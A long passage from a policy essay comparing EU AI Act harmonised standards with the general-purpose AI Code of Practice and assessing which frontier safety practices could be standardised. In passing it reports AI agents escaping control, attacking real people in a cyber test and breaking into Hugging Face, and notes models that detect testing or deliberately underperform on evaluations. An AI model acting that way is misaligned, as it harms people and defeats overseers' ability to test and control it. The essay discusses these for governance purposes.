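| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Still a draft in July |
| Robustness | No separate document among the main projects | |

EN 18286, on quality management, is a process standard and covers one subject out of ten, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said that it "changes everything".

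### Why the committee was late

JTC 21 could not simply adopt existing ISO and IEC standards. In October 2024, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research service, explained in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. A bank focused on its own objectives might treat a wrongly refused loan as lost business, but under the Act it has to consider the harm to the person it refused.

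The JRC found some relevant clauses in ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard, but judged that its aims and approach did not match the Act's. Existing international standards also did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. Documents containing only guidance were unsuitable too, because they cannot give a presumption of conformity. The committee therefore had to write most of the core requirements itself, within a programme of 37 standardisation activities.

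Disagreement slowed the work further. Members often struggled to agree on which new projects to start and what each should cover, which JRC described as testing the limits of the committees' decision-making. This is direct evidence that seeking consensus took time, but it does not show who disagreed or whether anyone stalled on purpose, and outsiders had trouble finding out. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had pressed the Commission about the two bodies' transparency rules and the range of experts on JTC 21.

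In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed the committee to skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this exceptional measure, under which comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version. That saves time but means publishing a text with known complaints against it. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*.

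### How late standards delayed the law

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, a delay of 16 months. For AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators' reasons included the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

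According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the Commission first proposed that the duties begin after the standards were ready, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as hiring. Any committee member who wanted to postpone the law would have benefited from each month of delay to the standards, up to that date. The final regulation removes this incentive by fixing the dates. But companies have now seen legislators move a deadline partly because a committee was late, and may expect them to do it again.

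If a standards committee fails to deliver, the Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" of its own. As with the regulator in the earlier bargaining example, this threat works only if committee members believe it, and by July 2026 the specifications were also late.

### How experts wrote the Code

The second route covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025, and duties for these models began on 2 August.

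The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part when work began in September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, collected comments after each one, and held separate workshops with the developers. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was mainly an attempt to streamline, clarify and simplify the text and add essential details, according to its introduction. Participants could respond to that draft through a survey until 30 March 2025. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began.

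Nine of these experts wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Two of the vice-chairs, Marta Ziosi and Markus Anderljung, co-wrote studies of AI standards discussed earlier. Roberts and Ziosi recommend newer institutions for leading-edge questions, so Ziosi is recommending a kind of process that she helped to run.

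Participants could object to a draft but could not vote it down. Developers had some leverage, because signing was voluntary and a code without signatures would have been an embarrassment. But a developer that refused to sign would still have to obey the Act and convince the AI Office that it complied in some other way. If the chairs had failed to produce an adequate code by August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself, so developers would have faced rules either way.

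### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

A developer that signs the code first writes a framework for handling severe risks. For each model, it then has to examine at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is not acceptable after allowing for a safety margin, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and assess it again.

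A developer must send the AI Office a report by the time its model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The report contains the developer's reasons for releasing the model, the test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test. The developer normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

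The chapter sets firm deadlines for a first report on serious incidents, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 |

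These deadlines are far shorter than the 84 days OpenAI, a signatory, took to notify Australia, but they apply only to reports to the AI Office and European authorities.

The chapter is much less definite about how dangerous a model may be. Samwald and colleagues require measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, but let the developer choose them. One developer might set its top tier for biology at a model that can guide a beginner through every step of making a weapon, and another at one that can save a trained biologist a month of work. Both could satisfy the wording, although each would have to justify its choice to the AI Office.

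The code left this gap even though no member had a veto. A standards committee might have left the same gap, and sceptics would have blamed its reluctant members. The chairs of the code may have worried about losing signatures, but it seems at least as likely that nobody knew where the limit should be. This supports the sceptics' second claim, that knowledge is unsettled, more than their first.

### Two meanings of "state of the art"

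The term "state of the art" has a different meaning in each route. In its request to CEN and CENELEC, the European Commission defined it as technical capability that is based on consolidated findings and "is accepted as good practice". This definition does not necessarily include research that is still experimental.

The Code requires more. Samwald and colleagues state that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Their glossary distinguishes this from "best practice", which it defines as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best at the time. A developer therefore cannot defend a weak test merely by pointing out that its competitors use it. The requirement applies directly to frameworks, model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates.

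Suppose developers use multiple-choice questions to test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, and researchers then show that models that fail the questions can still help novices in a laboratory. Under the definition in the standards request, a committee could reasonably wait until laboratory testing had become accepted practice before starting to revise the standard. The Code would require a developer to consider laboratory testing for its next model, even with no change to the Code's text.

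This is a clever way to keep a document current, but someone still has to decide whether the laboratory study was good enough to count. The developer decides first, and must keep a record of its reasons in case the AI Office asks. If the AI Office lacks the staff to challenge those reasons, "state of the art" could become as open to interpretation as "appropriate" in a committee text. The approach also gives little protection if the best available method is poor, because a developer can use it and still miss a dangerous ability.

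### Whether consultation weakened the Code

The third draft had 16 safety and security commitments and the final chapter has ten, but much of the difference comes from merging them. A comparison of three requirements gives a better idea of what changed:

| Requirement | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft | Meet at least level 3 on a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, or an equivalent | Set a security goal that covers non-state attackers and insiders; use the listed measures or alternatives that achieve the same aims |
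| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment not to retaliate | Non-retaliation is one example of a healthy risk culture; EU whistleblower law still applies |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions that the developer must justify |

The first two requirements became looser. RAND's third security level requires that a developer be able to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and an auditor could check whether the developer meets it. The final text names similar attackers but lets the developer decide more of the security target, and it mentions the RAND report only as an example of useful guidance. The detailed list of security measures partly makes up for this. The chairs kept their position on outside evaluation.

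According to Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice*, the final copyright chapter narrows one duty to websites that are recognised as persistent infringers when a developer collects data from them. It also adds a requirement that the documentation for open-source models warn users against infringing copyright.

So the later text was weaker in some places, even without a committee vote. The drafts alone don't show whether developers' comments caused this. A chair could have dropped the RAND level because companies disliked it, or because a fixed level from one American report seemed unsuitable for a European legal document.

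### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, apparently finding the safety rules easier to accept than those on copyright or transparency. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

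Judging by Roberts and Ziosi's interviews, the leading developers participated more in the Code than in the formal standards process. The Code may have been easier to join because it took nine months and dealt with their own products, and they also had a legal deadline to meet.

Signing the Code brings a smaller legal benefit than following a harmonised standard. It gives no presumption of conformity, and Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through an implementing act. In practice, signatories expect less paperwork and a more predictable regulator. They also belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. Those discussions could help them settle unclear points, or allow them to soften the Code through interpretation.

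The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can now demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October the Commission had held these powers for only ten weeks, too little time to learn how strictly it will interpret "state of the art" or whether it will challenge a developer's choice of tiers.

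### Speed and strictness compared

JTC 21 finished its first standard 38 months after the first request, while the chairs took a little over nine months to finish the Code. Even counting from August 2024, when the Act entered into force, the committee took two years, which is normal for a formal standard but more than twice as long as the Code took.

The comparison is unfair to JTC 21, which had a much bigger job. Its standards had to cover dozens of uses in many industries, for thousands of companies, while the Code's safety chapter concerns a handful of developers with similar products. The Code's drafters could also borrow from existing industry practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) goes through the third draft measure by measure and collects related passages from leading companies' public documents. JTC 21 found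 less that it could reuse. It also had to be more precise than a voluntary code requires, because a listed standard gives companies legal protection.

It is harder to say which route is stricter. The Code requires developers to use better methods and to hold back a model that fails their own criteria. But JRC did not expect the high-risk standards to set many numerical limits either. It thought a standard could not set an accuracy threshold for every system and should instead tell providers how to choose a suitable one and prove that it works. In both cases, the developer sets much of the target, and the result depends on whoever checks its reasons. The two sets of rules also address different harms. A committee can study thousands of hiring decisions to see whether a system treats applicants fairly, but it has no such record for loss of control.

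Consensus-based standards bodies give consumer groups and small companies a formal way to take part, although few can afford to use it. The speed figures don't measure this advantage. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that the Act in effect hands political decisions to standards bodies, which are supposed to make only technical ones. Replacing a committee with nine experts does not solve this problem, because the chairs of the Code could ignore any comment they disagreed with.

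The Act lets developers rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, and it provides for the Commission to request one. Neither the 2023 request nor its 2025 replacement covers these models, and none of the main JTC 21 projects that Portail Qualité listed in July 2026 is specifically about them. If the Commission's eventual request uses the same definition of "state of the art" as for high-risk systems, the standard could require less than the Code it replaces.

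## The case that standards raise the minimum level of practice

A standard that requires less than the best developers already do can still reduce risk if it changes what careless developers do. This argument works only if developers differ in how careful they are, standards spread good practice from the careful to the careless, and the careless account for a large part of the danger. Developers clearly differ, at least on paper, but it is much harder to say how much of the danger comes from the careless ones. The value of a higher minimum depends heavily on that share.

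### How much developers differ

The best public evidence comes from developers' frontier safety frameworks. Twenty companies have promised to publish one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had done so by December 2025. All twelve frameworks described safeguards for releasing a model, but only nine set capability thresholds. Eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven promised tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities.

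*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 percent, so much of the shortfall is in commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

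The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75 percent and the median score was 20 percent. It was narrowest in risk analysis and evaluation, at 39 percent against 17. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be a problem of adoption, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Risk analysis may need methods that nobody has developed yet. A standard can help much more with adopting existing practices than with developing new methods.

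These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has published. Three of the six researchers had also helped write the framework that supplied the criteria. The scores cover only the twelve companies that chose to publish, which do not include DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the full range of practice may be wider than the scores suggest.

### How good practice spreads

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, argued early on that standards could spread safe practice among AI developers. He noted, as Roberts and Ziosi did later, that companies readily adopt compatibility standards but need outside pressure to adopt standards that mostly benefit others.

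Cihon's main example was ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. Companies in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates by 2017, although certification could cost more than $100,000 per site. Certified companies gained a better reputation with environmental regulators. The standard notably reached middle-tier firms, which had not tried to stand out for their environmental record. Cihon added that the standard had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems. The number of certificates also does not measure how much pollution the standard prevented.

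Standards can also spread because companies want their competitors to face the same costs. After the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, DuPont lobbied for a global ban so that foreign rivals would have to stop using them too. An AI developer that has signed the EU's code has a similar reason to want the code's requirements adopted elsewhere.

Roberts and Ziosi's interviews suggest that ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, has not so far spread as ISO 14001 did. Cihon's account offers a reason, which is that incentives to adopt standards weaken as an activity gets further from a sale. Cloud companies widely adopted ISO's data security standards, which matter to customers choosing where to store their data. But some of the most dangerous moments in AI development may come during training or internal testing, before there is a customer. World Trade Organization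 rules do not help either, because they cover standards for products and related processes, not fundamental research. Cihon thought a standard for safety in basic research was unlikely without a concerted effort by the AI community.

Cihon later remarked that standards seldom change what the leaders do, in a comment on O'Keefe and colleagues' post *How Technical Safety Standards Could Promote TAI Safety* (TAI is transformative AI). He added that standards could be used to make the leaders safer, but that this would depart from how standardisation normally works.

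Good practice does not always begin with the most capable companies. On 16 of the 65 criteria, Stelling and colleagues gave the highest score to a company outside the five they counted as leaders in capability. For example, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised annual external audits, and NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. The leaders could copy these practices. However, companies outside the lead may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they don't expect to need them soon.

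### Five developers

An invented example shows when a higher minimum matters. Five developers each have some chance per year of a serious failure, such as a model that helps someone carry out a large attack. The last column gives the harm from a failure at each developer relative to one at A or B, which have the most capable models.

| Developer | Chance of failure per year | Relative harm |
|---|---|---|
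| A | 0.1% | 1 |
| B | 0.1% | 1 |
| C | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| D | 2% | 0.01 |
| E | 2% | 0.01 |

If every failure were equally bad, we could add up the chances. The total is 4.7 percent, or 4.7 expected failures per century. A standard that brought D and E down to 0.5 percent would cut the total to 1.7 percent. If A and B halved their risk instead, it would fall only to 4.6 percent.

The result reverses once each chance is multiplied by its relative harm:

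| Change | Simple total | Total weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 0.34 |
| D and E improve to 0.5% | 1.7 | 0.31 |
| A and B halve their risk | 4.6 | 0.24 |
| C improves to 0.1% | 4.3 | 0.26 |

With these weights, the standard removes less than a tenth of the expected harm. Raising the minimum lowers the risk at D and E by 1.5 percentage points each, which reduces expected harm by 3 times their weight. Halving the leaders' risk reduces it by 0.1. The two reductions are equal when the weight is about one-thirtieth, so raising the minimum does more good if failures at D and E would be more than a thirtieth as harmful as failures at A and B.

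Company C, in the last row, resembles the middle-tier firms that ISO 14001 reached. It is neither especially careless nor especially capable, but improving it does nearly as much good as making the leaders safer. A minimum of 0.5 percent would not affect C. To achieve this gain, the standard would have to require something close to the leaders' practice.

### Which set of weights is more realistic

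The example assumes that the most capable developers are also the most careful, and the published frameworks only partly support this. Among the five developers that Stelling and colleagues counted as leaders in capability, Anthropic scored 49 percent for governance and OpenAI 35. But xAI scored 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12, all below the median of 20 and well below G42's 38.

The result would be very different if one of the leading companies were careless. If D's models were as dangerous as A's, the weighted total would start at 2.32. Raising the minimum would cut it to 0.81, while halving the risk at A and B would leave it at 2.22. A low governance score on paper doesn't show that a company is twenty times as likely to cause a disaster, as D is in this example. Given these scores, though, it is unsafe to assume that a minimum would bind only minor companies.

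Followers also catch up. If training costs keep falling tenfold every two years, as in the estimates Ho and colleagues cite, a developer with a hundredth of a leader's budget could match the leader's present model in about four years, or sooner if it stole the model or copied a published one. The leader would have a better model by then, but a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen is about as dangerous in the follower's hands as it was in the leader's, unless defenders have used the time to prepare. If D's weight grew by a constant proportion each year, from 0.01 to 1 over those four years, it would pass one-thirtieth after about a year.

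How much careless developers behind the frontier matter depends on the type of harm. For misuse, a known level of ability is enough to cause a disaster, so these developers will probably matter a great deal within a few years. Loss of control may depend more on abilities that only the newest models have, in which case most of the risk stays with the leading developers. Since a formal standard takes two or three years to write, a committee that waits until the other developers' models are dangerous would finish too late.

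### What risk standards ask for that company frameworks omit

Existing standards could be a starting point for setting a minimum level of risk management. ISO 31000 gives guidance on managing risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025) compared both standards and two safety documents with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. It found that the frameworks often left out basic parts of the reasoning.

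| Step | What the standards call for | What the frameworks usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning responsibility | Make top management accountable, separate management from oversight, and provide enough resources | Name an officer or committee, but say little about resources |
| Setting limits | Explain how the organisation will define and measure likelihood and consequences | Set capability thresholds, seldom with reasons |
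| Finding risks | Search widely, and state the limits of what is known | Start from a fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Analysing risks | Combine several methods and estimate likelihood and severity | Rely mostly on tests of the model, without explaining what a score means for risk |
| Reducing risks | Justify the safeguards, plan how to apply them, and judge the risk that remains | List possible safeguards, seldom with a plan |

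The most serious of these omissions is probably the missing link between capability and risk. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. An AI framework typically describes a scenario instead, such as a model that significantly helps someone with basic technical training to make a weapon, without estimating how likely an attack would then be. Without such estimates, nobody can tell whether a company's top tier for cyberattacks represents the same risk as its top tier for biology.

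The choice of standard also matters. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which lets an organisation focus on its own aims, a focus JRC found unsuitable for the EU AI Act. ISO 14971, the medical-device standard in the comparison, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which suits risks to people outside the organisation much better.

The frameworks also contain useful practices that these standards lack or rarely mention. Some include channels for reporting serious incidents, testing by outsiders, and quick checks that trigger a fuller evaluation when a model shows early signs of a dangerous ability. They name safeguards for AI models, such as misuse filters and staged release. Developers introduced these practices in about two years, while ISO normally reviews a standard every five years.

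A careless developer that followed ISO/IEC 23894 would have to explain its decisions and keep better records, but it would learn much less about which tests to run on a model. Ziosi and colleagues left ISO/IEC 42001 out of their detailed comparison because it is broader still. Combining the standards with the frameworks, as Ziosi and colleagues recommend, would not fill every gap. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies a score of zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

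### Legal pressure on careless developers

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives standards a small role. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. On standards, the law requires only a description, so a developer could report that it took very little from ISO/IEC 23894. It would then have to defend that choice to anyone who compared its framework with a competitor's. If a committee later wrote a demanding standard for frontier models, this requirement would draw attention to it without any change in the law.

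SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A promise to consider pausing development "as appropriate", a phrase that Stelling and colleagues found in use, is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to pause at a stated threshold. A standard would reduce this problem only if the law required developers to follow it, because otherwise they could still choose their own wording.

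Negligence law may put pressure on developers even where no statute applies. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts ask what care was reasonable, not only what was common. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo.

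The same reasoning could apply to developer D. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and would cut D's annual chance of causing a $1 billion loss from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The safeguard would prevent an average of $15 million in losses a year, three times its cost. A court could call D careless for omitting it even if D's competitors had omitted it too. A published standard would help the victims by showing that developers knew about the safeguard and could afford it.

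No court has to accept this extension, and negligence law applies only after someone has been hurt. As noted earlier, a company also cannot pay out more than it owns. Nuclear power has a similar problem. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1957 American law that caps liability for an accident at the insurance available to the industry but does not limit the damage an accident could cause.

### When leaders lower their own practice

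Standards might also keep leading companies from weakening their commitments. Anthropic, which scored highest of the twelve companies, had presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with less open changes elsewhere. But it still dropped one of the firmest promises in the field without needing anyone else's consent.

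Two other leading companies weakened their written commitments in 2025. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind removed some numerical benchmarks, such as a doubling in the speed of AI research. It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk compared with competitors' models. These changes may not reflect what the companies do internally, and some may correct badly designed promises, but outsiders often had no explanation from which to judge.

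Companies that set their safeguards by comparing their risk with competitors' can start a downward spiral. Before version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had already said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached the same capabilities, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to press the US government for regulation in that case. Meta's strictest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If one company relaxes its safeguards under such rules, the others have a reason to relax theirs. A minimum that everyone followed would stop the decline at a known level. This is a stronger argument for standards than the argument that they spread good practice, because it applies to the leading companies too.

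However, a committee might not have preserved the pause pledge. In December 2025, eight of the twelve published frameworks contained conditions for halting development. If the twelve companies had voted under ISO's ballot rule on requiring such conditions, and the four without them had voted no, the requirement would have failed because a third of the votes were against it. A company can also stop following a voluntary standard, although people would probably notice this more than a change to its own policy. And a low minimum would still allow the leaders to take much more risk. In the example, A and B could let their risk grow fivefold before reaching 0.5 percent.

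### Whether the minimum becomes a ceiling

Critics worry that the standard itself could cause such a slide, because careful developers may decide that compliance is enough. If A and B slipped to 0.5 percent while D and E improved to the same level, the simple total would fall from 4.7 to 2.5, but the weighted total would rise to 1.11, more than three times what it was without a standard. With those weights, A and B would cancel the benefit of improving D and E if each slipped from 0.1 percent to just 0.115 percent.

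One commenter on *How Technical Safety Standards Could Promote TAI Safety* similarly objected that a developer that wants to be safe will have to go beyond any standard, so working through its clauses would only be a distraction. The commenter added that this work could slow down the most responsible developers and let one that ignored standards reach the most powerful AI first. Another commenter, who works in the field and admitted a bias, replied that leading developers would have the resources to take part and would face more public scrutiny if they did not. A third didn't expect standards to solve the problem of making AI share human goals, but thought they could limit how quickly an AI agent escapes control, for example by restricting its internet access. The third commenter's argument looks stronger after the break-outs of 2026, since developers can check an agent's internet access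 without first agreeing on how to make the agent trustworthy.

A low standard does not necessarily make every company less safe. SawStop kept selling its blade-stopping table saws although UL's standard never required them, and it had a commercial reason to exceed the minimum. An AI developer may also have reason to exceed the minimum if its customers care about safety or its leaders fear a disaster. A developer that was cautious mainly because it was unsure what others expected is more likely to settle at the minimum once a committee has written it down.

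Careful drafting can reduce the risk. ISO 31000 calls for organisations to keep improving how they manage risk, and the EU code holds developers to the state of the art, so the minimum can rise without a new text. The tugboat case also helps, because a leading developer that knows of a better, inexpensive safeguard cannot be sure that following common practice will protect it in court.

It is harder to stop people from treating a certificate as proof of safety. The certified Korean workplaces that Joo and Baek studied did not have a significantly lower injury rate than uncertified ones, but a visitor could not learn that from seeing the certificate. Legislators might also hold off on regulating because an AI standard exists, much as Congress told the consumer product regulator to defer to adequate industry standards. As another commenter complained, standards often cost hundreds of dollars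 each, so a politician or journalist who hears that a developer is certified may have to buy the standard to find out what it requires.

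## Which frontier safety practices are ready to be standardised

A committee can write a useful standard before experts agree on everything. The aviation committees required independent checks without agreeing on why they worked, and the UL 4600 panel standardised the argument for a vehicle's safety while leaving the vehicle's design open. But a committee that standardises the wrong part of a practice may lock in a bad test or help a dangerous model to earn a certificate. The earlier cases suggest five tests for deciding what a committee on frontier AI could standardise now:

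| Test | Question | What happens if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Do most experts agree on what good practice is? | Members fight over the method or settle on vague wording |
| Repeatability | Would two competent teams get the same result? | A certificate depends on who did the work |
| Durability | Will the practice still work on the next generation of models? | The standard is out of date when it appears |
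| Outside checking | Can someone outside the company tell whether it complied? | A careless developer can claim to comply |
| Safe correction | Could the committee find and fix a mistake before it causes serious harm? | The first sign of a mistake may be a catastrophe |

Few practices fully meet every criterion. The criterion that should carry the most weight is whether mistakes in a standard can be corrected safely. A committee can add a useful question missing from a reporting form the following year, but if a required test fails to detect that a model can help design a pathogen, the developer may release the model before anyone notices.

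### Three kinds of open problem

Ziosi, who led the Oxford comparison of company frameworks with risk-management standards, has since helped to catalogue what remains unsolved. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reviewed research on every stage from planning to mitigation. They describe 39 problems and label all but one by what stands in the way:

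| Obstacle | Problems | Example | What a committee could do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scientific or technical consensus | 8 | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model for good | Very little, because no reliable method exists |
| Conflict with established risk management | 18 | Tying the acceptable level of risk to actual harm | Choose between two incompatible approaches, or wait |
| Poor implementation | 12 | Defining serious incidents consistently | Write a common requirement |

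Machine unlearning, for example, tries to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge. It usually suppresses the knowledge without removing it, so users can often bring it back with clever prompts or a little further training. A standard that required unlearning today would certify a safeguard that attackers can undo, and more negotiation would not produce a better method.

Developers' thresholds also conflict with established risk management, because they usually leave out the likelihood of harm, which older safety standards include. A committee writing a standard now would have to either omit likelihood or require estimates that nobody yet knows how to make reliably. Researchers have to reconcile the two approaches before a committee can standardise thresholds.

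Some safety practices are held back by poor implementation, meaning that people broadly agree on what to do but do it unevenly or not at all. A standards committee can supply much of what is missing, such as a single definition, a common format and a text that customers and regulators can cite. A standard could help immediately only with problems of this kind.

Even so, not all 12 are ready to be standardised. One that is not is how to compare risks when developers measure them against different baselines, which the companies themselves describe as unresolved. Another is how to give an AI system goals that minimise harm to society in many different settings. The totals are also a poor guide to how mature each area is, because Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area may have few listed problems because nobody understands it well enough to criticise it. They did not cover security.

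### Advice from institutes, companies and scientists

The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, published its priorities on 12 October 2026. According to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and dangers now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. The institute wants to work out best practice with developers and thinks this could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to make anything mandatory.

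An international network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. The guidance has the narrower aim of helping outside evaluators produce comparable results. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing what to test, running and scoring the test, drawing out what a model can do, and keeping logs. The network plans to turn to AI agents next.

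The Frontier Model Forum's reports on its member companies' practices make only cautious claims about methods. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the measurement of AI safety as relatively immature, and *Frontier Capability Assessments* offers only a snapshot of current practice. Agreement is further along on which dangers to consider. The Forum's report on thresholds finds an emerging consensus on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, and every member's framework covers at least two of these three.

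*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) says the science is comparatively mature for child safety, where the main obstacles include standardisation and adoption. For example, developers could share filters that remove abuse material from training data. For biological weapons and loss of control, the report calls for new tests and methods. It followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

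These groups disagree about what is holding safety back. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The AI Security Institute puts more emphasis on practices that do not yet exist, but its own experience supports Casper and Mindermann's view. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents it had given internet access took sustained action against real people. The Institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, none of which required a scientific breakthrough. Tighter internet access will not solve the much newer problem of models recognising when someone is testing them.

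The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Stephen Casper helped write both the list of open problems and the Singapore report, and the head of the Frontier Model Forum sat on the Singapore steering committee.

### Verdicts on twelve practices

A committee could standardise the format of several practices, but not the substance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every company policy METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two types of threshold. One identifies an ability that could enable extreme harm. The other is used to decide whether a model with that ability is safe enough to release after the developer adds safeguards. A standard could require developers to set both and give their reasons. But it could not yet fix the levels,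 because developers describe dangerous abilities in different terms, and some treat a threshold as a reason to stop while others treat it as a reason to add safeguards.

Tests of a model's full abilities are in a similar position. The institutes' guidance could become a minimum standard of effort, such as giving the model the tools and number of attempts that a real user would have. That would expose lazy testing but not a model that deliberately performs badly. Casper and Mindermann say such behaviour is already a major challenge to safety testing in practice.

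Tests of misuse safeguards have no meaningful pass mark yet. Ziosi and colleagues describe a public competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. A small team that finds no way past a safeguard may have lacked skill or time. A standards committee could still require developers to report how many people tried to get past a safeguard, for how long and with what access.

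OpenAI has moved towards safety cases since its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026 it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question whether safety cases suit frontier AI, because an argument about known dangers can create false confidence about unknown ones. A committee could still standardise the format, as the UL 4600 panel did.

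Security for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is closer to being ready for standardisation. Companies have protected valuable data for decades, and RAND's scale describes levels of protection that an auditor could check. The main worry is that a developer can't recall a stolen copy.

| Practice | Verdict | Main weakness | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Ready | Agreement on a few terms | Glossaries exist, but "threat modelling" can mean threats to a system or threats from it |
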